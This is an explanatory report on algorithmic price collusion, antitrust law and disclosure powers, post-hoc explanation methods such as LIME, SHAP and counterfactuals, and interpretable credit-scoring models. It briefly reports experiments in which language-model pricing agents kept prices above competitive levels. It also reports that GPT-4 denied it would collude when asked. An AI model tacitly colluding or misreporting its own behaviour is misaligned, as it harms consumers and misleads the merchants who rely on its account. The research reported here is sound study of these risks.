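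Real markets are more varied than these experiments. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that nearly all such experiments use identical algorithms and that most have only two sellers, although theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion is harder with more sellers. Fish and colleagues did test two sellers with different instructions, one on each set. Both still priced above the competitive level, but the seller with the more competitive instructions earned more than its rival. A seller might therefore want to switch to those instructions, which would lower prices somewhat.

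### Evidence from petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in stations' pricing behaviour, such as how often they changed prices. Most of the changes they found happened around the time the software became widely available.

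A station might adopt pricing software because its local market is already changing, which would exaggerate the software's apparent effect. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and her co-authors therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict adoption by each station, since a chain-wide decision is less likely to depend on conditions in one town. They estimated that adoption raised margins by 9 per cent at stations with competitors but had no such effect at those without. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28 per cent if both adopted and didn't change if only one did.

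This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because a program that was only better at predicting demand should also have helped a station with no rivals. But the pattern doesn't show how the software weakened competition. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or the stations may have had the same supplier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a shorter account of the study, discusses software suppliers as possible hubs for collusion among their customers. The researchers could not inspect the software, but an authority could narrow the question considerably just by asking each station for its software contract.

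Prices can also rise without an agreement among sellers or algorithms that have learned to punish price cuts. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a 2023 study by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, who found that prices rise for all sellers when some can change theirs faster than others. A slow seller has little reason to cut its price if it knows a fast rival will immediately undercut it. An investigator who read both sellers' pricing programs line by line might find nothing wrong with either.

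### When nobody agreed

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination that still requires some contact between companies. Neither prohibits a shop from watching its rival's prices and responding intelligently, even if that means choosing not to undercut them.

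Two shops that separately install profit-seeking programs have therefore probably done nothing illegal, even if customers end up paying cartel prices. The owners may not know what strategy the programs have learned. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered no, so even a merchant who checks might be falsely reassured.

Glad argues that intent lies in a person's decision to contribute to a system and rely on it. He told the lawyers in his audience that "the model did it" is not a defence, and that a company needs to understand how its pricing technology works. He also expects automation to leave more evidence than a traditional cartel, because queries and changes of settings are logged, and engineers, data scientists and account managers can all become witnesses. His argument is persuasive when rivals knowingly put confidential data into the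 same model. It helps much less if two shops share nothing, because a complete log would show only that they never agreed.

In a 2018 article, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed making certain pricing algorithms illegal in themselves. Courts look for communication between managers partly because they can't directly observe why a manager keeps prices high. But they can test a program by feeding it a rival's price cut and seeing whether it retaliates. His proposal would make inside access more central to competition law than it was in RealPage.

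Deciding what to ban is difficult. Shops match each other's price cuts in healthy markets, and banning this would protect high prices. A rule against punishing rivals for price cuts would miss most of Frick's simulations, in which prices stayed high without punishments strong enough to deter a cut. Such a rule seems more workable for a program that answers a small cut with a much larger one than for a language model that lowers its price by 2 cents for each euro a rival cuts.

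### The laws that followed

California and New York passed laws in 2025 that restrict conduct involving shared pricing software, but neither law requires companies to reveal how their software works.

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, amends the state's antitrust statute. It prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Such conspiracies were already illegal, so this prohibition adds little. The bill also prohibits coercing someone into adopting the algorithm's recommended price, even without an agreement among rivals. A common pricing algorithm is any method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data, confidential or not, to influence a price.

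The bill's change to court procedure may matter more for transparency. A complaint under the state's antitrust statute must now allege a plausible conspiracy, but it need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. A plaintiff often has only public prices as evidence until she gets past this first stage, when she can usually demand documents, data and sometimes code from the defendant.

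New York's law covers only residential rents and has applied since 15 December 2025. It targets software that collects data on rents, vacancies or leases from several landlords, processes them, and recommends rents or other terms. Suppliers may not use such software to facilitate an agreement not to compete, and the law treats landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents by its recommendations as having made such an agreement. An enforcer can therefore focus on what the software does with landlords' data and need not find evidence that the landlords met to fix rents. RealPage sued the state in November 2025, arguing that the law suppresses lawful speech, including advice based on public data.

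A federal bill that Congress has not passed would combine both approaches. The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, which Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would presume an agreement when competitors share sensitive information through a pricing algorithm. It would also make companies disclose their use of pricing algorithms and let enforcers audit them.

In *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, a commentary from the free-market Reason Foundation, Terziev and Gulker (2026) complain that fragmented, vague laws leave suppliers and users unsure what they may do. They have a point about California's definition, which seems broad enough to cover ordinary software that two shops use to track each other's public prices. But using such software is an offence there only if it involves conspiracy or coercion, so the uncertainty is smaller than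 the definition alone suggests.

### Powers to compel access

Authorities don't need a new ban to demand information, and some can already require much more than documents.

| Power | What the authority can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 21 of the EU's Digital Markets Act | Data, algorithms, information about tests, and explanations of all of these | The European Commission may use it only to enforce that Act, which mainly concerns gatekeepers |
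| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Information, and a demonstration or test that the company must carry out | The testing power belongs to the regime for the most powerful digital companies |
| Section 6(b) of the US FTC Act | Written answers and documents for a study, without suspicion of an offence | The company writes the answers, and the FTC can't use the order to run its own tests |
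| The RealPage judgment | Training documents, code, pseudocode and interviews | It binds one company for up to seven years |

Under Article 21, the Commission can ask for the algorithm and for someone to explain it, which helps when the material is too complex to understand without help. A company that supplies incorrect information risks a fine of up to 1 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But if the Commission suspects an ordinary cartel, such as one between two headphone shops, it has to rely on its older general powers to request information and search premises.

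The CMA can also make a company generate new evidence. It could order a marketplace to rerun searches with only the brand of a product changed, a test that outside researchers could not perform on Amazon. For two self-learning pricing programs, an equivalent test would cut one seller's price in a simulation and record how the other seller's program responds.

In October 2026, the FTC sent orders under Section 6(b) to Delta, Walmart and seven other companies. Such orders work well for finding out which software an industry uses and what data go into it. They are less useful for learning how a model behaves, because a company can accurately list every input without knowing what its program would do if a rival cut its price.

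### India's self-audit

The Competition Commission of India (CCI) has asked companies to examine their own systems first. It released a market study of artificial intelligence on 6 October 2025, according to the law firm TTA's *Competition, October 2025* (2025). Outlook Business' *Why India's Antitrust Agency Has Its Eyes On AI* lists the risks the study identified: algorithmic collusion, companies favouring their own products, and control of critical inputs by a few firms. A guidance note attached to the study describes how a company can audit itself.

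The audit has six components, according to *CCI Pushes for AI Self-Audits to Safeguard Competition*, a summary by another law firm, Fox Mandal. It starts with governance, where the company assesses its risks and decides who is responsible for them. The company then reviews how it designed and developed the algorithm, and continues the checks through deployment and monitoring. Boards and managers should look for hidden anti-competitive outcomes at each of these stages, CCI chairperson Ravneet Kaur said in remarks reported by LatestLY. According to Outlook Business, the company should also document how its models make decisions, trace where the training data came from, and build in safeguards that an auditor can verify.

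A headphone shop following this procedure might first make one director responsible for its pricing program. The director would ask what goal the engineers had set and whether the program takes rivals' prices into account. She would trace the training data to make sure none came from a competitor's confidential records. Before launch, the engineers would simulate a rival's price cut and file the results. After launch, they would watch for increases in margins that costs and demand couldn't explain, and record any change to the program.

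None of this is binding, and the CCI asked for documentation of how models make decisions rather than a full explanation of every output. TTA calls the approach "light touch". Kaur described the note as an initial step, and the commission plans workshops, a think tank and pilot audits to inform later enforcement. It also plans to build its technical capacity, which suggests one reason for its restraint. An authority that can't yet check detailed explanations gains little by demanding them. Another reason is that a company using a neural network may be unable to give an explanation that is both full and faithful. Documents about data and design are easier to produce and, judging by RealPage, often contain what an investigator needs.

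Self-audits are least effective for programs that learn to collude, because whether a program keeps prices high depends partly on the program it competes with, and a shop can test only its own. Its engineers can simulate a rival's program, but the real one may behave differently. If two competitors exchanged their pricing software to test the programs together, they would risk an investigation. An authority that can compel access to both programs could run them against each other.

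## How faithfully can the decisions of a complex model be explained?

A company that uses a neural network cannot read the reasons for a decision off a table of points, but several methods can compute a post-hoc explanation for almost any model. These explanations are often correct, yet correct explanations of the same decision can point to different causes. The most popular kind is also less useful than people tend to assume for predicting what would happen if they changed something.

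Suppose a shop charges €120 for headphones if the customer has both a premium phone and an address in a rich postcode, and €100 otherwise. If a customer asks why they paid €120, the rule is a complete answer. A neural network may combine hundreds of inputs in this way, so its owner needs a program to explain its decisions. If the owner first tries each program on the shop's rule, anyone can check the program's explanation against the rule.

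### Local approximation

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method called LIME, which relies on the fact that even a very curved line looks almost straight over a short enough stretch. To explain one decision, LIME creates many variants of the case by switching off some of its features (individual inputs, such as the customer's phone). It sends the variants to the model and records the outputs, so it needs only black-box access. It then fits a simple formula to those outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few features, and counts the variants closest to the original case most heavily. The weights in the formula are the explanation, which is called a feature attribution because it gives each input a share of the credit for the output.

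If *f* is the model and *g* the simple formula, LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

L measures how much *g* differs from *f* near the case, π sets how quickly a variant loses influence as it becomes less similar to the case, and Ω penalizes complexity.

The headphone rule distinguishes only four kinds of customer. If all four have equal influence, the best-fitting formula is €95, plus €10 for a premium phone, plus €10 for a rich postcode. It predicts €115 for the customer who complained, which is €5 too low. If the customer with neither feature has almost no influence, because she is the least similar to the one who complained, the formula becomes €80 plus €20 plus €20. This correctly predicts €120 for the customer who complained, but is €20 too low for a customer with neither feature. The formula attributes €10 or €20 to the phone, depending on a setting the engineer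 chooses.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model's output curves sharply even close to the case, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind. They suggested measuring how well the simple formula fits and reporting this with the explanation. When they tested LIME on simple models whose important features they knew, it recovered more than 90 per cent of those features. This is only indirect evidence about neural networks, because nobody has a correct list of the features that matter in them. LIME also chooses its variants at random, so two runs can give somewhat different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) was an early study of this uncertainty.

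### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. To explain a model, researchers treat the features as the players. The payoff is the gap between the model's output for this person and its output for a reference case. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method known as SHAP on this idea. The share of feature *i* is

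φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ v(S ∪ {*i*}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the change in output from the reference case when the features in S take the real customer's values. In words, the program starts with the reference customer's features and changes them one at a time to the real customer's. It records how much the price changes when feature *i* is changed, and averages this over every possible order.

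The reference customer has neither a premium phone nor a rich postcode and pays €100. If the phone changes first, the price stays at €100, then rises to €120 when the postcode changes. If the postcode changes first, the price rises only when the phone changes. The phone's share is its average contribution over the two orders, ½ × 0 + ½ × 20 = €10, and the postcode's share is the same.

If the reference is instead a neighbour with the rich postcode but an ordinary phone, who also pays €100, the phone's share becomes €20 and the postcode's becomes zero. Her postcode is already the same as the customer's, so switching it has no effect, while switching her phone adds €20 regardless of which is switched first.

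Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the credit has three attractive properties: the shares add up to the gap, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This settles which explanation is right only after somebody has decided what it means for a feature to be missing, and there are several ways to do that. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, concluded that the versions in use give such different results that the uniqueness proof loses its meaning.

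An explanation can conceal discrimination, depending on how it is calculated. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) imagined a removal company whose software recommends every man and no woman. In their made-up data, 90 per cent of applicants are men, and every good lifter is a man. For a man who lifts well, SHAP as originally defined assigned 0.05 each to his sex and his lifting ability, although the software does not use lifting ability. Lifting received credit because knowing that an applicant lifts well makes it certain that he is a man. A common variant that disregards this correlation assigned 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting. Merrick and Taly recommend interpreting every attribution relative to a comparison group, so anyone who gives an explanation should also name that group.

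### Counterfactual explanations

A person refused a loan may not care how much each feature contributed to the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling her instead what would have changed the result. In its example, a lender tells someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough. The EU's Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation in CK's case. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes counterfactuals as the standard approach in machine learning for helping people understand decisions about them.

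Counterfactuals are also easy to verify, because anyone with access to the model can enter the changed facts and see whether the result changes. Deciding which of the many true counterfactuals to give is harder. Wachter and colleagues define the ideal one as the smallest change that produces the other result, but somebody has to decide whether a £15,000 difference in income is a smaller change than two more years at the same address. They accept that no single measure is right, and suggest that several varied counterfactuals will often be more useful than one.

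*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) says that the advice is useful only if the change corresponds to something the person can do, the change doesn't affect other parts of her life that matter to her, and the lender is still using the same model when she applies again. An applicant who changes jobs to earn £45,000 may find that the lender now counts her short time with the new employer against her. The lender's statement was true for someone who differed from her in income alone, but changing jobs also changed how long she had been with her employer.

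### Five correct answers

In the headphone example, the shop has at least these explanations to choose from:

| Method | What the shop tells the customer |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with a customer who has neither feature | Her phone added €10 and her postcode €10 |
| Shapley values, compared with a customer who has only the rich postcode | Her phone added €20 and her postcode nothing |
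| Shapley values, compared with a customer who has only the premium phone | Her postcode added €20 and her phone nothing |
| Counterfactual about the phone | With an ordinary phone, she would have paid €100 |
| Counterfactual about the postcode | With an address in another postcode, she would have paid €100 |

Each of these is correct, as anyone can confirm from the rule. The two counterfactuals each change one feature, so a duty to report the smallest change wouldn't decide between them either. If the shop would rather not discuss charging people by neighbourhood, it can compare her with her neighbours and report that the postcode added nothing. She will probably conclude that where she lives didn't matter, although she would have paid €20 less at a different address.

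American lenders already make a similar choice when they pick the comparison group for their principal reasons. A regulator could limit this choice by setting the method and comparison group in advance, or by requiring disclosure of every counterfactual that changes a single feature. In the headphones example, the two counterfactuals together give nearly the whole rule, while either one alone leaves out half of it.

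A company can also deliberately mislead with its explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) found that outside auditors would seldom be able to tell.

### How often methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how much popular explanation methods differ when they explain the same prediction by the same model. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had often run into disagreement. Most of them cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the result up or down. One recalled a loan refusal where one method found that a bankruptcy had counted in favour of refusal and another found that it had counted against refusal.

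The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, across four datasets and eight models. One dataset covered 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. The methods disagreed more about loan applicants, who had 20 features each, and about news articles. But on images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.9.

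These methods should sometimes disagree, because some measure how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature, while SHAP compares the person with a reference group. Disagreement therefore doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. An expert could choose the method that fits the question, but few seem to. Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study in which 14 participants reported such disagreements in their own work. Seven had a personal rule of thumb, such as a favourite method, and five had no way of resolving the conflict. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

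Faithfulness is hard to measure because different tests of it can disagree. One common test deletes the features that an explanation names and checks how far the output falls. Another keeps only those features and checks how much of the output survives. An explanation of the €120 price that names only the phone passes the first test perfectly, because removing the phone removes the whole €20 surcharge, but it fails the second completely, because the phone alone adds nothing. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A high faithfulness score may therefore depend on the engineer's choice of test as well as on the explanation.

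*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes an earlier proposal, which was to train the model itself so that different explanation methods agree more about it. A company's choice of method would then matter less. But two methods can agree and both leave out something important, so agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. A convincing tone is also weak evidence, which is a particular concern when language models explain their own reasoning.

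### What an attribution cannot reveal

Many people use an attribution to predict how a model's output would change if an input changed. If an applicant learns that her income counted in her favour, she will probably expect a higher income to help further. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a large family of methods, this inference can be no better than a guess.

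Suppose a shop's price depends only on how often a customer has visited its site. A customer with ten visits pays €110, and the reference customer, with none, pays €100. SHAP attributes €10 of her price to her visits. In one model, the price rises by €1 with every visit, so an eleventh visit would raise it to €111. In another, the price climbs to €115 at five visits and then falls by €1 with each further visit, so an eleventh would lower it to €109. The attribution is the same for both models because it depends only on the prices at zero and ten visits, so it doesn't show whether another visit would raise or lower her price.

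The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the gap between the model's output for this person and its average output for the reference cases. It is linear if, when the model simply adds up separate effects, each feature's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the reference case to the real one.

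The proof also assumes that some of the reference cases lie outside the range of changes that the person is asking about. If the reference customer had made nine visits, the attribution would be plus €1 in the first model and minus €1 in the second, so its sign would be correct in both. Finally, the proof assumes that the model comes from a class flexible enough to vary freely outside that range, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

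Under these conditions, suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide between two ways the model could behave near the person's case, such as rising or falling. For any attribution and any behaviour near the case, some model in the class has both. The guaranteed chance of being right when the model rises and the guaranteed chance of being right when it falls therefore add up to at most 1. A coin toss already reaches that limit, with a half for each.

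This result covers the worst case, and real models might rarely have such awkward shapes. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They changed features slightly and compared the model's response with what the attributions implied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and methods based on tiny changes did much better on some of the tables, but no better than guessing on the images. Lending and pricing models mostly use tables, so the mixed result on tables is more relevant to consumer law.

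The theorem still leaves much that a company can explain:

- If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly.
- For very small changes, measuring the model's sensitivity at the person's own values works.
- For larger changes, the company can query the model repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for a model with ten features whose output never changes faster than its inputs, about 20,000 queries would show whether a 5 per cent change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1 per cent. This test would raise no false alarms and catch over 90 per cent of real effects.

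The company that runs the model can easily make twenty thousand queries, but a shopper cannot. SHAP still gives a correct way to divide the gap between a person and a reference case, but it is a mistake to use that division as advice.

### Equally good models, different reasons

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model that the company happened to use. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers and considers two rules. One is to refuse people who moved house recently, and the other is to refuse people with a new bank account. The rules agree for 900 borrowers, because people often open a new account when they move, and both are right about 810 of them. The rules conflict for the other 100, and each is right about 50. Both rules are 86 per cent accurate, so the lender has no reason, based on the records, to prefer either.

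Suppose a lender can choose between two simple rules, one that rejects applicants who have recently moved and one that rejects applicants with a new bank account. A woman who has just moved and opened an account is rejected under either rule, but the reason cited in her letter depends on which one the lender chose. Her friend, who has moved but kept his old account, gets the loan only under the second rule. The reasons and decisions can differ because the features overlap, which leaves several models about equally good at predicting from the same records. This happens even though both rules are simple enough to need no post-hoc explanation.

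Researchers call such a collection of models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of this research, reports that models in a Rashomon set often give conflicting feature attributions. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses models that disagree about the decision itself. Such disagreement gives an applicant like the friend grounds to question whether his refusal was fair, since it is hard to justify the refusal by the model's accuracy when an equally accurate model would have accepted him.

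A lender may switch between such models without meaning to, because training involves random choices. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can at once match each trained model, stay the same across retrainings, and order every feature without ties. They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Their credit example uses two closely related features, income and the ratio of debt to income. Over 20 retrainings on the same data, SHAP can rank income as the most important feature about half the time and the debt ratio the other half.

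Most of these rankings describe a model's behaviour across all applicants, so 68 per cent isn't the share of individual refusals whose reasons would change. But individual refusals can still be affected. If the lender refuses an applicant in March, and again in April after routinely retraining its model, it might give her two different main reasons, both accurate, although nothing about her has changed.

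Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to train at least 25 models and average their attributions. In their tests, fewer than 1 per cent of the rankings then flipped, but some features came out tied. That seems fair when the data can't separate two features. However, a lender that decides with one model and explains with the average of 25 isn't describing the model that refused the applicant. It could avoid this by using the models' average score to make its decisions too. The Shapley values of an averaged score are the average of the models' Shapley values, so the stable explanation would then also be faithful.

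### Finding errors and supporting an appeal

Defenders of post-hoc explanations can accept all of this and still argue that an imperfect explanation is worth having if it helps people catch mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with a model they had deliberately trained badly. It learned to use snow to tell wolves from huskies, because every wolf in its 20 training photographs stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning.

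At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After LIME highlighted the parts of each picture that mattered to the model, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked twice without explanations, so the students might have improved a little just from the second look. But the change is large, and the explanations revealed the flaw that the researchers had planted.

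In another of their experiments, participants had no training in machine learning. The model sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94 per cent on ordinary tests but only 57 per cent on new websites, because it relied on accidental details such as words in message headers. Participants looked at LIME's explanations and marked words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds, which together took about 11 minutes, the retrained models did much better on the new websites. A consumer group or a regulator's staff could plausibly find similar faults in a lender's model this way.

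Explanations have helped people less when they must judge one case at a time. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) asked 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, to decide whether cases were risky. In 3,735 reviews, participants saw the model's score either alone or with one of eight versions of a Shapley explanation. No version reliably made them more accurate, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50 to 60 per cent. Better scores on standard tests of explanations, including faithfulness, were not associated with greater clarity or confidence.

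These results are compatible. Snow in the background is an absurd reason to call an animal a wolf, and it recurs from picture to picture, so a person who sees several explanations will notice it. A fraud analyst looking at one payment has no such pattern to notice, and a plausible list of reasons may reassure her. This is a problem for laws that give people the right to have a human review an automated refusal, because reading the explanation next to the score may make the reviewer more certain without making her more accurate.

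Applicants can use an explanation to appeal a decision if it exposes a factual error, and none of the objections to attributions weakens that kind of appeal. Wachter and colleagues intended counterfactuals partly for this purpose. If a lender tells a woman that she would have been approved if she hadn't missed a payment, and she has never missed one, she knows what to dispute and which bank statement to send.

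Appealing is much harder when the facts are right but the applicant thinks the model is wrong about her. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a different result, for example by paying off a debt. It finds counterfactuals and LIME of limited value for contesting. A counterfactual may show an applicant that a longer stay at her address would have helped, but it assumes the lender was right to count that. To argue otherwise, she would need to know whether people who moved recently repay less often. The lender may have that information, but an explanation of her refusal doesn't include it.

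## Would requiring simpler models solve the problem?

A lender that uses an interpretable model needs no post-hoc explanation. Rudin, the computer scientist who wrote *The Right to a Glass Box* with Garrett, argues that switching to such a model would usually reduce accuracy only a little. Evidence from tabular data partly supports her, although complex models did better by a few points in recent comparisons on credit data. A law requiring the switch would also need someone able to judge whether a simple model was good enough.

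### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a model doesn't have to be complex to be accurate, despite the common belief that it does, at least for data in which each column means something, such as "missed payments". In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a later statement for a US Senate forum, Rudin adds that the outcomes in such tables are usually uncertain. A photograph either contains a chair or doesn't, and a complex model can get the answer right more than 99 per cent of the time. No model can predict loan defaults that well, because a credit record doesn't reveal whether the borrower will lose her job next year.

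Her reasoning relies on Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that perform about equally well. If uncertainty limits how accurate any model can be, many models will come close to that limit, and a large and varied collection of them probably includes a simple one. She proposed this as a hypothesis in 2018, and in her Senate statement she refers to later mathematical proofs that support it.

A readable model can also become more accurate because people can correct it. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Her team gained much more by reading the models, noticing errors in the data and trying again.

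Garrett and Rudin argue that the government should have to justify any black box it uses in a criminal case. New York's highest court instead requires a defendant to show a particular need to see the software used against him. Garrett and Rudin object that criminal records are full of errors, which lawyers and judges can't detect if they can't follow the model. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes in more than 130 answers. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1 per cent of them, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error. She also reports that three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS in data from Broward County, Florida.

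### A credit score on an index card

The simplest models of this kind add up points. Suppose a lender uses the following invented score, in which more points mean more risk.

| Item | Points if true | One applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past 12 months | 3 | 3 |
| Owes more than half of her card limit | 2 | 2 |
| Oldest account is less than three years old | 2 | 0 |
| Applied for credit at least three times in six months | 1 | 0 |
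| Has at least ten accounts in good standing | −2 | 0 |
| Total | | 5 |

A formula converts the total into a probability of default:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score − 5) / 2))

The lender can print the risk for each score under the points, so nobody has to calculate it. A score of 2 means a risk of 18 per cent, 3 means 27 per cent and 5 means 50 per cent. If the lender refuses everyone above 20 per cent, this applicant fails. Paying down her card would lower her score to 3, which isn't enough. Waiting until the missed payment is more than a year old would lower it to 2, and she would pass even with the same card debt. She can work this out herself, so the lender can't steer her towards the counterfactual it prefers.

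Experts used to write such scores from experience, or fit a statistical model and round its numbers, which can make the score much less accurate. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced a program that learns scores from data within minutes. It looks for small sets of items that predict well, keeps many sets that are almost as good as the best, and tries multiplying the weights in each by different amounts before rounding them to whole numbers. On breast biopsy data, it produced two scores with different items and nearly the same accuracy. A lender with such a choice could pick the score whose items it found easier to defend.

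The program that builds a sparse decision tree adds another yes-or-no question only if this reduces the error rate by more than a set amount, such as 1 percentage point. An additive model has a separate curve for each feature. It finds an applicant's value on each curve, reads off the corresponding score and adds up the scores. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular version that builds the curves from many small trees.

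### How much accuracy a lender would give up

Researchers often compare credit models by their AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Rudin's best-known example is a 2018 competition, sponsored by the credit-scoring company FICO and others, in which entrants were asked to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models did as well as the black boxes, and that later models small enough to fit on an index card matched deep learning on the same data. The data cover home-equity credit lines, and *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that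 half the borrowers had fallen at least 90 days behind. That share reflects how the sample was drawn, and an ordinary lender would see far fewer defaults.

Broader comparisons are less favourable to simple models such as logistic regression, lenders' traditional method, which gives each feature a fixed weight. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 study by Stefan Lessmann and colleagues that tested 41 methods on several credit datasets and found that combining many models consistently raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.05. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 datasets. TabPFN-3, a neural network that its developers had already trained on many other tables, performed best. CatBoost, which adds up many small trees, was the best conventional method.

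| Model | AUC | Correct among 100 defaulters and 100 others | Average error in the predicted default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 138 | 1.4 points too low |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 135 | 1.3 points too high |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 128 | 0.1 points too low |

Ten more correct answers in 200 matter to applicants as well as lenders, because in some of those ten cases the simpler model would have wrongly treated an applicant as a likely defaulter. TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate in all 14 datasets, but a lender can correct for that afterwards.

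Complex models beat an old simple one in this benchmark, but that doesn't show they beat the best interpretable models, because Baesens and colleagues didn't test points scores, optimised sparse trees or additive models. They also note that studies of newer interpretable methods often find little loss of accuracy.

Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested a new additive model on 300 tables from many fields, and it ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods. They also removed a region from each of 40 datasets, trained the model on the rest and tested it on the missing part. The new model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading tree-based method. That could matter to a lender whose future customers differ from its past ones, although these 40 tests involved predicting quantities, not defaults.

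However, this additive model is much harder to read than an index card because it has a term for every pair of features as well as for each feature alone. One credit dataset in Baesens's benchmark has 23 features, which would give up to 253 pairs to inspect. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) warns that such pairs can produce patterns that contradict financial intuition, even in models considered interpretable.

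Rudin's claim that accurate interpretable models often exist for tabular data therefore seems right. In her Senate statement, she goes further and claims that interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes on such data, but nobody has shown this for credit data in general. Adding the best interpretable models to the benchmark of 14 datasets would be the most useful missing experiment.

### Images, text and proxies

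The argument is much weaker for images and text, where a single pixel or word means little alone. For images, Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training images. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows, adding up the similarity scores to reach its decision. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes her colleagues derived them from. A person can see which parts matched, but not necessarily why the network scored them as similar. She offers no equivalent for the language models behind chatbots.

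Credit scoring doesn't always use only tabular data either. Baesens and colleagues describe research that uses social media posts, psychological tests and written text, partly to assess people with little credit history. If a rule required simpler models only for tabular data, a lender could avoid it by adding text. Extending the rule to all types of data might keep out information that would help some of these people get a loan.

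A readable model can also discriminate. Suppose 30 per cent of applicants from one ethnic group have an oldest account under three years old, compared with 15 per cent from another. The invented score does not use ethnicity, but its third item adds two points twice as often in the first group. Nobody can learn this from the card, so an investigator would need the applicants' records and would have to check whether people with new accounts default more often.

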